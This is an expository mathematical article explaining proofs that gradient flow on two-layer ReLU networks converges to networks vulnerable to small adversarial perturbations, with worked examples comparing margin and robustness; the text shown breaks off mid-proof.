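# Proofs that gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks converges to non-robust networks

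## What do the theorems claim, and what is needed to read them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a neural network assigns it the wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in 2013. Researchers have since developed many attacks and defences, but they still disagree about the cause. One suspected cause is training itself. Many settings of a network's weights fit the same data, and a training method's tendency to reach particular ones is called its implicit bias.

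Since 2022, a group of theorems has confirmed this suspicion in a case small enough for a complete proof. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), and they are trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved the first theorem, for training points that are nearly orthogonal to one another. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended it to data that fall into many clusters. If gradient flow fits such data and runs forever, it approaches a network on which one small perturbation, added or subtracted, flips the predicted label of every training point (or of nearly every new example, for clusters). Yet other networks of the same kind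 classify the same data correctly and withstand far larger changes.

The claim has three parts:

- *Existence.* Some two-layer ReLU network classifies the data correctly and is robust.
- *Convergence.* Gradient flow approaches a KKT point, a set of weights that satisfies certain first-order equations.
- *Fragility.* Every KKT point is non-robust.

Without the existence part, the other two would prove little about training. If positive and negative examples lie close together, any classifier that gets both right must have its boundary in the narrow gap between them, so no training method could produce a robust one. Frei and colleagues chose well-separated clusters for this reason. In both settings, the existence proof gives an explicit robust network with one neuron for each example or cluster.

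The convergence part is an older and much more general theorem. The fragility part is proved by algebra on the KKT equations, without tracking the path of training. Because the proof is split this way, the result does not depend on the network's width or starting weights, but it applies only if training fits the data.

### The network and its training

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be training inputs with $d$ coordinates each, and let $y_i = \pm 1$ be their labels. A two-layer ReLU network with $h$ hidden neurons computes

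$$N_\theta(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{h} v_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max(0,z).$$

Neuron $j$ has a weight vector $w_j$, a bias $b_j$ and an output weight $v_j$. It is active on $x$ when $w_j\cdot x+b_j$ is positive. The vector $\theta$ contains these parameters for all neurons, and training adjusts all of them. The sign of $N_\theta(x)$ is the predicted label. The margin of example $i$ is $y_iN_\theta(x_i)$, which is positive exactly when the network classifies that example correctly.

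Training lowers the average loss

$$L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_iN_\theta(x_i)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is either the exponential loss $\ell(q)=e^{-q}$ or the logistic loss $\ell(q)=\log(1+e^{-q})$. Both losses shrink as the margin grows and never reach zero. Under gradient flow the weights follow the differential equation $d\theta/dt=-\nabla L(\theta)$. The ReLU has a kink at zero and therefore no derivative there. The theory replaces the missing derivative by the Clarke subdifferential, the set of all averages of the slopes found arbitrarily close by. At the kink of the ReLU this set is the whole interval from 0 to 1.

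Much of the theory relies on how the output of these networks scales with their parameters. Multiplying all the weights and biases by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^2$, because each term contains one factor from the hidden layer and one from the output layer. Networks with this kind of scaling are called homogeneous. The networks have no bias added to the output, because it would break this scaling. Because of homogeneity, the sign of the output and the distance from any input to the decision boundary depend only on the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$.

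Homogeneity also explains why the weights never stop changing during training. If every example has margin 1, the exponential loss is $e^{-1}$, about 0.37. Doubling $\theta$ raises every margin to 4 and cuts the loss to $e^{-4}$, about 0.02. No finite $\theta$ minimizes the loss, and the norm of $\theta$ grows without bound, but its direction can converge. $\theta(t)$ converges in direction to $\tilde\theta$ if $\theta(t)/\|\theta(t)\|$ tends to $\tilde\theta/\|\tilde\theta\|$. The theorems about the end of training all concern this limit.

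### The margin problem and its KKT conditions

The limit direction is tied to an optimisation problem, the parameter-space margin problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

The maximum-margin problem is to find the smallest weights $\theta$ that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Because the network is homogeneous in $\theta$, this is equivalent to fixing the norm of $\theta$ and maximizing the smallest margin. The margin here is the size of the output relative to the size of the weights. For a linear classifier without a bias, this equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary, but in general it does not.

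The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are to a constrained problem what a zero derivative is to an unconstrained one. Each constraint receives a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge 0$, and the gradient of $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$ must equal the sum of the gradients of the margins, weighted by the $\lambda_i$. For a single neuron this gives

$$w_j=\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,y_i\,v_j\,\sigma'_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad b_j=\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,y_i\,v_j\,\sigma'_{ij}.$$

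Here $\sigma'_{ij}$ is the slope of the ReLU of neuron $j$ at example $i$. It is 1 if the neuron's input is positive, 0 if the input is negative, and some number between 0 and 1 if the input is exactly zero. In addition, $\lambda_i=0$ unless example $i$ has margin exactly 1.

At a KKT point, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. Only inputs with margin 1 contribute, and only to neurons whose pre-activation on them is nonnegative. Positive examples have positive coefficients and negative examples have negative ones if the neuron's output weight is positive, and the signs are reversed if it is negative. The neuron's bias is the sum of the same coefficients, so it can't vary independently of them to keep the neuron inactive on irrelevant examples.

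Two examples are enough to see the equations at work. Take $d=99$, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be orthogonal vectors of norm $\sqrt{99}$, and give them the labels $+1$ and $-1$. One KKT point with two neurons has $\lambda_1=\lambda_2\approx 0.1$ and $v_1=-v_2\approx 0.316$. Its first neuron has

$$w_1\approx 0.0316\,(x_1-0.01\,x_2),\qquad b_1\approx 0.0313,$$

and the second neuron is the same with $x_1$ and $x_2$ exchanged. On $x_1$ the first neuron receives an input of about 3.16, which its output weight turns into an output of 1. On $x_2$ the contributions of the weight vector and the bias cancel, so the neuron sits exactly at its kink, with slope $\sigma'_{21}=0.01$. The fractional slope looks like a technicality, but without it the equations for this neuron have no solution: a neuron built from $x_1$ alone would have a positive bias and would therefore be active on $x_2$ as well.

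This network is not fragile. Its decision boundary lies halfway between the two points, about 7.0 from each, and no classifier's boundary can be farther from both. When the two classes are of comparable size, the perturbation in the theorem of Vardi and colleagues has a size of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. This is too large to indicate fragility at $n=2$, but it shrinks as $n$ grows, so networks trained on many points are fragile.

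### Where gradient flow ends

The convergence theorem has two sources. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that every limit point of $\theta(t)/\|\theta(t)\|$ is the direction of a KKT point. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that there is only one such limit point. Together, for the networks defined above:

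*If at some time $t_0$ the average loss is below $1/n$, then gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point of the parameter-space margin problem. The loss tends to zero and the norm of the weights tends to infinity.*

The theorem places no condition on the width, the starting weights or the data. An average loss below $1/n$ at time $t_0$ guarantees that the network already classifies every example correctly. With the exponential loss, the $n$ losses then add up to less than 1, so each one is below 1 and each margin is positive. The same threshold works for the logistic loss as Frei and colleagues define it, because they take logarithms to base 2, which makes the loss at margin zero equal to 1. With natural logarithms the loss at margin zero is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so the average has to fall below $(\ln 2)/n$. A threshold of $1/n$ would be too weak, since an example with margin $-0.3$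 has a loss of only 0.85, and the total could stay below 1 with that example misclassified.

Lyu and Li worked with a smoothed version of the margin. For the exponential loss it is

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta)=\frac{-\ln\sum_i e^{-y_iN_\theta(x_i)}}{\|\theta\|^2},$$

which differs from the smallest margin divided by $\|\theta\|^2$ by at most $\ln n/\|\theta\|^2$, a gap that vanishes as the weights grow. They showed that $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases after $t_0$. More precisely, if one measures time by the logarithm of the norm, $\ln\|\theta\|$, then $\ln\tilde\gamma$ rises at least at twice the squared speed at which the direction turns. But $\tilde\gamma$ has an upper bound, while $\ln\|\theta\|$ runs to infinity. There must therefore be moments, arbitrarily late, at which the direction hardly turns at all, and at those moments the weights nearly satisfy the KKT conditions.

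This argument alone does not exclude a direction that drifts forever among several KKT points. Lyu and Li gave an example of a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles endlessly. Ji and Telgarsky ruled out such behavior for "definable" functions, a technical class that excludes endless oscillation and includes ReLU networks with these two losses. For these functions, the curve that $\theta(t)/\|\theta(t)\|$ traces on the sphere has finite length, so the direction converges.

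However, a KKT point need not solve the margin problem. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two neurons, no biases and two inputs, $(1,\frac14)$ and $(-1,\frac14)$, both labelled $+1$. Suppose one neuron starts with a positive output weight and is active on both inputs, while the other is active on neither. The inactive neuron receives no gradient and never moves, so its share of the growing weight vector shrinks to zero. The active neuron ends up pointing straight up between the inputs, with $w=(0,2)$ and $v=2$ after rescaling to margin 1, for a total squared norm of 8. Using one neuron per input would also achieve margin 1, with a squared norm of about 3.9. The limit is not even a local optimum, because a small change that makes the inactive neuron active can lower the norm while keeping the margin at 1. Common random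 initialisations produce this start with constant probability, and the gap in norm can be arbitrarily large for inputs that point in nearly opposite directions.

A proof about the optimal network would therefore not be enough for the fragility theorems, since gradient flow may converge to a different network. The proofs instead establish fragility for every KKT point. This result also goes against a 2019 suggestion by Lyu and Li that longer training, by enlarging the margin, might make networks more robust. They did observe noticeable improvements in robustness in their image-classification experiments.

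### What counts as robust

The robust radius of an input is the size of the smallest Euclidean perturbation that changes its predicted label. The theorems concern how this radius grows with the dimension $d$, and they use two definitions:

- *On training points.* A network is $R(d)$-robust if no perturbation whose size becomes negligible next to $R(d)$, as $d$ grows, changes the label of any training input.
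- *On fresh examples.* The same must hold for a new input drawn from the data distribution, with probability tending to 1.

Vardi and colleagues define robustness on the training points. They argue that robustness should be easier to achieve there than on new data, which makes a failure there more significant. Frei and colleagues prove their result for new examples, where most work on adversarial examples measures robustness. Both definitions ignore constant factors, so a network whose robust radius is $0.01\sqrt d$ at every input still counts as $\sqrt d$-robust.

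In both papers the inputs have norm equal to or of the order of $\sqrt d$, which corresponds to coordinates of size about 1. A classifier that uses both labels can then be at most $\sqrt d$-robust. Two points on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ are at most $2\sqrt d$ apart, and if they have opposite labels, the label must change somewhere on the line between them. At least one of them therefore has a robust radius of at most half their distance. For example, when $d=10{,}000$, the inputs have norm 100, and an evenly spread perturbation of size 1 changes each coordinate by 0.01.

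Other authors scale their inputs to norm 1. Dividing all distances by $\sqrt d$ and all inner products by $d$ converts to that scale. The symbol $\kappa$ denotes the largest absolute inner product between two different training inputs.

| Quantity | Inputs of norm $\sqrt d$ | Inputs of norm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible robust radius | order $\sqrt d$ | order 1 |
| Largest inner product | $\kappa$ | $\kappa/d$ |
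| Perturbation for $n\sim d$ almost orthogonal points | order 1 | order $1/\sqrt d$ |
| Perturbation for $n\sim\sqrt d$ random points (up to logarithms) | order $d^{1/4}$ | order $d^{-1/4}$ |

For any fixed network the conversion is exact, since multiplying each $w_j$ by $\sqrt d$ makes up for the smaller inputs. For KKT points of networks with trained biases it is not. Inserting the two KKT equations into the input of a neuron gives

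$$w_j\cdot x_i+b_j=\sum_{l=1}^n\lambda_l\,y_l\,v_j\,\sigma'_{lj}\,(x_l\cdot x_i+1),$$

and the $+1$, which comes from the bias, does not shrink with the inputs. At norm $\sqrt d$ an example enters its own sum with the factor $d+1$, and every other example enters with a factor of at most $\kappa+1$, which can be far smaller. At norm 1 these factors become 2 and at most $\kappa/d+1$, so even orthogonal examples interfere strongly with one another. The effect on the theorem is drastic. Vardi and colleagues require $n\le (d+1)/(3(\kappa+1))$, and the same condition worked out for inputs of norm 1 would allow no dataset at all. To carry a result about trained biases from one scale to the other, one has to treat the bias as the weight of an extra input coordinate, fixed at 1, and shrink that coordinate to $1/\sqrt d$ along with the rest.

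### Networks with random weights

Before 2022, proofs of this kind concerned networks with random weights. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, considered ReLU networks with Gaussian weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that for any fixed input $x$, a perturbation of size about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ flips the output with high probability. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved the same for two-layer ReLU networks wider than the input dimension, as long as the width is not close to exponential in $d$. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any constant depth, and Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial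 Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed many other activations. These perturbations exist because the networks are nearly linear around the input. At an input of norm $\sqrt d$, the output and its gradient both have size about 1, and the gradient changes so little nearby that a step of bounded length changes the output's sign. The proofs cover only untrained networks. Training makes the weights depend on the data, and whether the network stays nearly linear is a question that Bartlett and colleagues left open. Daniely and Schacham also trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and found adversarial perturbations only a few units long for most of 1,000 images of norm 28, which is evidence that trained networks can be fragile too.

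## Why can a larger margin in the weights mean a smaller distance to the decision boundary?

For a linear classifier, a larger margin is the same as a larger distance to the boundary. Suppose the classifier computes $w\cdot x$, without a bias, and every training example has a margin of at least 1. The distance from $x_i$ to the decision boundary is $|w\cdot x_i|/\|w\|$, which is at least $1/\|w\|$, with equality when the margin is exactly 1. The smallest $w$ that gives every example this margin therefore has its boundary farthest from the nearest example. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of this $w$ whenever a linear classifier can separate the data. Lyu and Li started from this older result in their theorem on homogeneous networks.

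The argument works because the quantity that training keeps small, $\|w\|$, is also the slope of the output, meaning how fast the output changes as the input moves. In a two-layer network, training keeps the norm of all the parameters small, but the slope near an input is the length of the sum of $v_jw_j$ over the neurons that are active there. A neuron that is inactive near $x_i$ therefore adds to the norm but not to the slope at $x_i$.

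### What a small norm guarantees

To compare networks, it helps to give each one a single cost. Multiplying $w_j$ and $b_j$ by a positive number and dividing $v_j$ by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Half the squared norm of the neuron's parameters is smallest when its two layers have equal norm, and it then equals $|v_j|\sqrt{\|w_j\|^2+b_j^2}$. The cost of a whole network, after this balancing, is

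$$C=\sum_{j=1}^{h}|v_j|\sqrt{\|w_j\|^2+b_j^2}.$$

Solving the parameter-space margin problem therefore means minimizing $C$.

A small $C$ does guarantee some robustness. A perturbation of size $r$ changes the output of neuron $j$ by at most $\|w_j\|r$, so it changes the output of the network by at most $Cr$. If every margin is at least 1, every robust radius is at least $1/C$. Lyu and Li based their suggestion about longer training on a more general bound, that the robust radius is at least the margin divided by the maximal slope.

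But $1/C$ is only a lower bound, and it can be very loose. It allows for the worst case, in which all the neurons are active at the same input and the perturbation moves all their contributions in the same harmful direction. Lyu and Li saw signs of this looseness in experiments with a convolutional network on handwritten digits. Between 38 and 10,000 passes through the training data, the margin relative to the weights grew about 21-fold, and robustness clearly improved. Between 935 and 10,000 passes, the margin still grew 2.6-fold, but robustness improved little or not at all for some perturbation sizes. They suggested that the network's local slope might also be changing during training.

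### Two explicit robust networks

The robust network of Vardi and colleagues has one neuron for each training example. Their theorem needs inputs of norm $\sqrt d$ and a constant $c'<1$ such that no two different inputs have an inner product larger than $c'd$ in absolute value. Neuron $j$ then has

$$w_j=\frac{2x_j}{d(1-c')},\qquad b_j=-\frac{1+c'}{1-c'},\qquad v_j=y_j.$$

With this bias, neuron $j$ is active only on inputs whose inner product with $x_j$ exceeds $d(1+c')/2$. This threshold is halfway between $d$, the inner product of $x_j$ with itself, and $c'd$, the largest inner product another training input can have with $x_j$. Neuron $j$ therefore receives an input of 1 on its own example and at most $-1$ on every other example. So only neuron $i$ is active on $x_i$, and the network outputs $y_i$.

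The weight vectors have norm $2/((1-c')\sqrt d)$, so a perturbation of size $(1-c')\sqrt d/4$ changes the input of any neuron by at most $\tfrac12$. The neuron for $x_i$ still receives at least $\tfrac12$ and the others still receive at most $-\tfrac12$, so the sign of the output does not change. The same reasoning works for every perturbation smaller than $(1-c')\sqrt d/2$, twice the size used in the proof.

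This construction needs at least as many neurons as examples, but it doesn't otherwise limit the number of examples. For points drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, Vardi and colleagues show that $c'=\tfrac12$ works with high probability as long as the number of points is at most a fixed power of $d$. For example, for a million such points in 10,000 dimensions, there is almost certainly a network with a million neurons whose robust radius is at least 12.5 at every point.

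Frei and colleagues adapted the idea to clusters. Their inputs are a cluster mean $\mu_j$ of norm $\sqrt d$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 1 in each coordinate, and the means are nearly orthogonal. The robust network has one neuron per cluster, with

$$w_j=\frac{4\mu_j}{d},\qquad b_j=-2,$$

and the cluster's label as its output weight. At the mean of its own cluster the neuron receives an input of 2, which leaves room for noise. For large $d$, with probability tending to 1, a new example gives at least 1 to the neuron of its own cluster and at most $-1$ to all the others. The weight vectors have norm $4/\sqrt d$, so a perturbation of size $\sqrt d/8$ again changes each neuron's input by at most $\tfrac12$ and cannot flip the label.

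The noise can be much longer than $\sqrt d/8$. With $d=10{,}000$ and a standard deviation of 1, the noise vector has a length of about 100, while the guaranteed radius is 12.5. The noise does no harm because it points in a random direction, so its component along any one mean is small. It typically shifts a neuron's input by about 0.04.

### The same data, fitted at different costs

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict between margin and robustness with inputs along the coordinate axes, $x_i=\sqrt d\,e_i$ for $i=1,\dots,d$, where $e_i$ is the $i$-th unit vector. The first half have the label $+1$ and the second half $-1$. With $d=10{,}000$, each input has one coordinate equal to 100 and the others equal to 0.

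The robust construction uses one neuron per example, each with a negative bias. Because the inputs are orthogonal, $c'=0$ and the construction becomes $w_j=2x_j/d$, $b_j=-1$. Neuron $j$ is active only when coordinate $j$ exceeds 50. Starting from a positive example $x_i$, no perturbation smaller than $\sqrt d/2=50$ can switch off neuron $i$ or switch on any other. At size 50 the output can reach zero. Making it strictly negative also requires raising the coordinate of a negative example above 50, so the total perturbation must exceed $\sqrt{d/2}\approx 70.7$. That is half the distance between two inputs, so no classifier could do better on both of them.

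**One neuron per example, without a bias.** Now let $w_j=x_j/d$ and $b_j=0$. Every example still has margin 1, and each neuron has a smaller weight vector and a smaller bias than before, so this network is better for the margin problem. But at a positive example $x_i$, every other neuron has input exactly 0, at the kink of its ReLU. Raising all 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative examples by 0.04 activates 5,000 neurons. Each subtracts 0.0004 from the output, and together they subtract 2, which takes the output from $+1$ to $-1$. This perturbation has size $2\sqrt2\approx 2.83$. Half of it brings the output to zero, and the robust radius is about 1.41.

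With the formula, we can quantify this comparison and add a third network, which Vardi and colleagues do not use in their example.

A network with one averaging neuron per class also gives every example margin 1. One neuron has the weight vector $w_+=\frac1d\sum_{y_i=1}x_i$ and output weight $+1$, the other has $w_-=\frac1d\sum_{y_i=-1}x_i$ and output weight $-1$, and neither has a bias. Wherever both are active, the network is the linear function $(w_+-w_-)\cdot x$, whose slope is 1, so the robust radius is 1. The perturbation $-\frac1d\sum_i y_ix_i$ moves a positive example to the boundary and changes each of the 10,000 coordinates by 0.01.

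The costs follow directly from the formula:

- Each neuron with a bias of $-1$ costs $\sqrt{4/d+1}\approx 1.0002$, and 10,000 of them cost about 10,002.
- Each neuron without a bias costs $1/\sqrt d=0.01$, and 10,000 of them cost $\sqrt d=100$.
- Each averaging neuron costs $\frac1d\cdot\sqrt d\cdot\sqrt{d/2}=1/\sqrt2$, and the two together cost $\sqrt2\approx 1.41$.

| Network | Neurons | Cost $C$ | Guaranteed radius $1/C$ | Actual radius |
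|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per example, bias $-1$ | 10,000 | 10,002 | 0.0001 | 50 |
| One per example, no bias | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.41 |
| One averaging neuron per class | 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |

As the weight norm falls, the guaranteed radius rises, as in the linear case, but the actual radius falls. For the averaging network, the guarantee is nearly exact because both neurons can push the output toward the decision boundary at the same time. For the network with negative biases, it is too low by a factor of about 500,000 because it adds up the slopes of 10,000 neurons, only one of which is active near any training input.

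Averaging keeps the weights small because the sum of 5,000 orthogonal vectors of equal length is only $\sqrt{5{,}000}\approx 71$ times as long as one of them. A single neuron along that sum covers the whole class with weights of total size 0.71, while 5,000 separate neurons need a total of 50. The same sum makes the network fragile, since its output depends on the directions of all the examples at every input. Frei and colleagues use the same contrast to explain their result for clusters. Near a given input, the output of their robust network depends on the direction of one cluster, while the output of a linear classifier built from the sum of the cluster means depends on all $k$ directions.

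In any network without biases that fits these data, the norm of each neuron's input weights times the absolute value of its output weight, summed over all neurons, is at least $\sqrt2$. The outputs on the 5,000 positive examples must add up to at least 5,000, and only neurons with positive output weights can add to that total. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the inputs that one neuron receives from 5,000 orthogonal examples of norm 100 add up to at most $100\sqrt{5{,}000}\,\|w_j\|$. The sum over neurons with positive output weights must therefore be at least $5{,}000/(100\sqrt{5{,}000})=1/\sqrt2$, and the same holds for neurons with negative output weights. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, reached a matching conclusion for regression. Among the bias-free networks that reproduce given labels exactly on orthogonal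 inputs, those with the smallest norm are equivalent to two neurons, one along the label-weighted sum of each class.

Most of the robust network's objective value in the margin problem comes from its biases, but even if biases were not counted, the value would be 200, twice that of the network without biases and about 140 times that of the averaging network. A much smaller bias also improves robustness considerably. With $w_j=x_j/9{,}900$ and $b_j=-1/99$, each neuron outputs zero until its coordinate exceeds 1. This network has an objective value of about 143 and a robust radius of 19.8, because the best attack lowers the coordinate of $x_i$ by 2 and raises 97 coordinates of the other class by 2 each. Compared with the network without biases, its radius is 14 times as large and its objective value is 43% higher. It is still a far worse solution to the margin problem than the averaging network.

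### What changes with trained biases

The example is only an illustration, and the fragility theorem does not cover it, for two reasons. First, it has $n=d=10{,}000$ points, but the theorem allows at most $(d+1)/3$, or 3,333, when the inputs are orthogonal. Second, when training also adjusts the biases, neither of the networks without biases satisfies the KKT equations exactly. For $w_j=x_j/d$, the equations require a bias of 0.0001, not 0. The robust network violates them more severely, because its neurons have a bias of $-1$ and the equations require $+0.0002$.

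On these data, the equations rule out every network with one separate neuron per example. Suppose a neuron with a positive output weight had a zero or negative bias. Any negative example with a nonzero coefficient would then give the neuron a negative input, which would force that coefficient to be zero. Only positive coefficients would remain, so their sum, which is the bias, would be positive, a contradiction. Every neuron with nonzero weights therefore has a positive bias. This makes a neuron with a positive output weight active on all the positive examples, including any that do not yet contribute to its weight vector, so each of them enters with its full multiplier $\lambda_i$. When the inputs are exactly orthogonal and the biases are trained, such a neuron at a KKT point therefore has to average over the positive examples.

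An exact KKT point of this kind takes only a small correction to the averaging network. For $n=d$, the positive neuron points along

$$\sum_{y_i=1}x_i-\frac13\sum_{y_i=-1}x_i,$$

and it has a positive bias that cancels its input on the negative examples exactly. The negative neuron is its mirror image. The cost falls from 1.41 to $\sqrt{3/2}\approx 1.22$, and the robust radius is still 1.

The same calculation works for any even number $n$ of orthogonal points split equally between the two classes, and the radius at the corresponding KKT point is $\sqrt{d/n}$. For 3,332 points, which is within the theorem's limit, the radius is 1.73. The network with a bias of $-1$ for each example still withstands any perturbation smaller than 50.

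For $n=2$ the formula gives $\sqrt{d/2}$, as in the earlier two-point example. A large margin and a large distance go together here because each class has only one example, so there is nothing to average. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) proves the same for an even smaller case, in which two ReLU neurons with fixed output weights are trained on the inputs $-1$ and $+1$, one from each class. Once the loss is low enough for both points to be classified correctly, gradient flow can converge to only one direction. The decision boundary for that direction is at 0, as far from both points as possible.

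## How is fragility proved for nearly orthogonal training points?

Orthogonal inputs with balanced classes are so symmetric that one can write down a KKT point and measure its robust radius. For other data this is rarely possible, and different starting weights may lead to different KKT points. Vardi and colleagues therefore never solve the KKT equations. They derive a few inequalities that every solution must satisfy, and these are enough to prove fragility. Their theorem is:

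*Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ have norm $\sqrt d$, let $\kappa$ be the largest absolute inner product between two of them, and let each class contain at least $cn$ of the points, for some $c>0$. Suppose that*

$$n\le\frac{d+1}{3(\kappa+1)}.$$

*Then for every KKT point of the parameter-space margin problem, at any width, there is a vector $z=\eta\sum_i y_ix_i$ with $\eta>0$ and $\|z\|=O\big(\sqrt{d/(c^2n)}\big)$ such that*

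$$N_\theta(x_i-z)\le-1\ \text{ if } y_i=1,\qquad N_\theta(x_i+z)\ge 1\ \text{ if } y_i=-1.$$

The sum in $z$ adds the positive examples and subtracts the negative ones. Positive examples move by $-z$ and negative examples by $+z$, so each moves away from its own class and toward the other. The proof shows that every training point starts with a margin of exactly 1 and ends with a margin of $-1$ or less. The theorem therefore guarantees that the output changes sign and is at least as large in magnitude as before, even if the weights are rescaled.

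The inequality also implies $n \le d$, so two neurons are enough to fit the data. Vardi and colleagues assume a norm of exactly $\sqrt d$ mostly for convenience. They expect that roughly equal norms, such as those of Gaussian inputs, would suffice.

### The quantities in the proof

Call a neuron positive or negative according to the sign of its output weight. The earlier formula for the input of neuron $j$ at $x_i$, multiplied by the output weight $v_j$, becomes

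$$v_j(w_j\cdot x_i+b_j)=\sum_{l=1}^n\lambda_l\,y_l\,v_j^2\,\sigma'_{lj}\,(x_l\cdot x_i+1).$$

The proof depends on the gap between the factor $d+1$ for $l=i$ and the factors of at most $\kappa+1$, in absolute value, for all other examples. Two sums record how much each example contributes to the network:

$$a_i^+=\lambda_i\sum_{v_j>0}v_j^2\sigma'_{ij},\qquad a_i^-=\lambda_i\sum_{v_j<0}v_j^2\sigma'_{ij}.$$

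The first is the total coefficient of example $i$ over all positive neurons, and the second is its total over all negative neurons. Both totals are nonnegative. We also write $\rho=n(\kappa+1)/(d+1)$, so the theorem's condition on $n$ becomes $\rho\le\frac13$.

### Every training point has margin exactly 1

The later steps lower the output at a positive example by 2. This flips the label only if the output started below 2, so the proof first rules out large margins by contradiction.

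Suppose some example $i$ has a margin above 1. The KKT conditions then set $\lambda_i=0$, so $x_i$ contributes nothing to any neuron, and its large output must come from the other examples. If $x_i$ is positive, only the positive neurons can raise its output, and each other example $l$ adds at most $(\kappa+1)a_l^+$ to their total. Let $\alpha$ be the largest of all the sums $a_l^+$ and $a_l^-$. Then

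$$1<(\kappa+1)\sum_{l\ne i}a_l^+\le n(\kappa+1)\,\alpha,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha>\frac1{n(\kappa+1)}.$$

A negative $x_i$ gives the same bound through the sums $a_l^-$. So some example $r$ has a large total coefficient. We can assume this coefficient comes from the positive neurons, $\alpha=a_r^+$, because the other case is symmetric. Since $\alpha$ is positive, $\lambda_r$ is too, so example $r$ has margin exactly 1.

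Could $x_r$ be a negative example? It would then lower the input of every positive neuron to which it contributes, with the factor $d+1$. But a neuron to which $x_r$ contributes must have a nonnegative input at $x_r$, because its slope there would otherwise be zero. The other examples would have to make up the deficit with factors of at most $\kappa+1$. Adding this requirement over the positive neurons gives

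$$(d+1)\,\alpha\le(\kappa+1)\sum_{l\ne r}a_l^+\le n(\kappa+1)\,\alpha,$$

which means $\alpha\le\rho\alpha\le\alpha/3$. No positive number satisfies this.

So $x_r$ is a positive example. Its own contribution to the output through the positive neurons is $(d+1)\alpha$. The other examples can reduce that by at most $n(\kappa+1)\alpha$, and the negative neurons can subtract at most the same amount again. Therefore

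$$1=N_\theta(x_r)\ge(d+1)\,\alpha\,(1-2\rho)>\frac{1-2\rho}{\rho}\ge1,$$

which is again impossible. The last inequality holds exactly when $\rho\le\frac13$, and this is where the 3 in the theorem comes from. The remaining steps need only $d-n\kappa>0$, although a larger $\rho$ would worsen the constant in the final bound.

### Moving against z never helps the neurons of the same sign

Let $u=\sum_l y_lx_l$ be the direction of $z$. The inner product of a neuron's weight vector with $u$ is

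$$w_j\cdot u=v_j\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,\sigma'_{ij}\,(y_ix_i\cdot u),\qquad y_ix_i\cdot u=d+\sum_{l\ne i}y_iy_l\,x_i\cdot x_l\ \ge\ d-n\kappa.$$

In a positive neuron, positive examples have positive coefficients and negative examples have negative ones. The signs in $u$ follow the same pattern, so the labels cancel in the inner product. Each example therefore contributes $d$ from its own squared norm, and the $n-1$ cross terms can reduce this by at most $n\kappa$.

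Here the proof requires $d-n\kappa$ to be positive, which holds because the condition on $n$ implies $n\kappa<(d+1)/3$. If $d-n\kappa$ were negative, the cross terms could outweigh an example's own term, and moving along $u$ could have the wrong effect on some neurons.

With $S_j=|v_j|\sum_i\lambda_i\sigma'_{ij}$ for the size of neuron $j$'s coefficients, the result is

$$w_j\cdot u\ge(d-n\kappa)\,S_j\ \text{ for positive neurons},\qquad w_j\cdot u\le-(d-n\kappa)\,S_j\ \text{ for negative ones}.$$

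Moving a positive example $x_i$ to $x_i-\eta u$ does not increase the input of any positive neuron, so the total contribution of the positive neurons to the output cannot increase either. The proof uses only this fact about them and does not rely on a decrease, because some may already be inactive at $x_i$ and others may switch off during the move.

### The opposing neurons first reach zero, then push the output down

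The same move raises the input of every negative neuron by at least $\eta(d-n\kappa)S_j$. Active negative neurons then subtract more from the output. But a neuron whose input is far below zero could stay inactive throughout the move and leave the output unchanged. Vardi and colleagues address this by splitting the move into two stages, $\eta=\eta_1+\eta_2$.

The first stage needs a limit on how far below zero an input can be. If neuron $j$ is inactive at $x_i$, its slope there is 0, so $x_i$ contributes nothing to $w_j$ or $b_j$. Every term in the neuron's input at $x_i$ then comes from another example and has a factor of at most $\kappa+1$, which gives

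$$w_j\cdot x_i+b_j\ge-(\kappa+1)\,S_j.$$

Choosing $\eta_1=(\kappa+1)/(d-n\kappa)$ raises the input by at least $(\kappa+1)S_j$, which is exactly enough to cover the worst case. Because the deficit and the rise are both proportional to $S_j$, one value of $\eta_1$ works for all negative neurons, whatever the size of their weights.

After the first stage no negative neuron has an input below zero, so any further rise reduces the output. The second stage lowers it by at least

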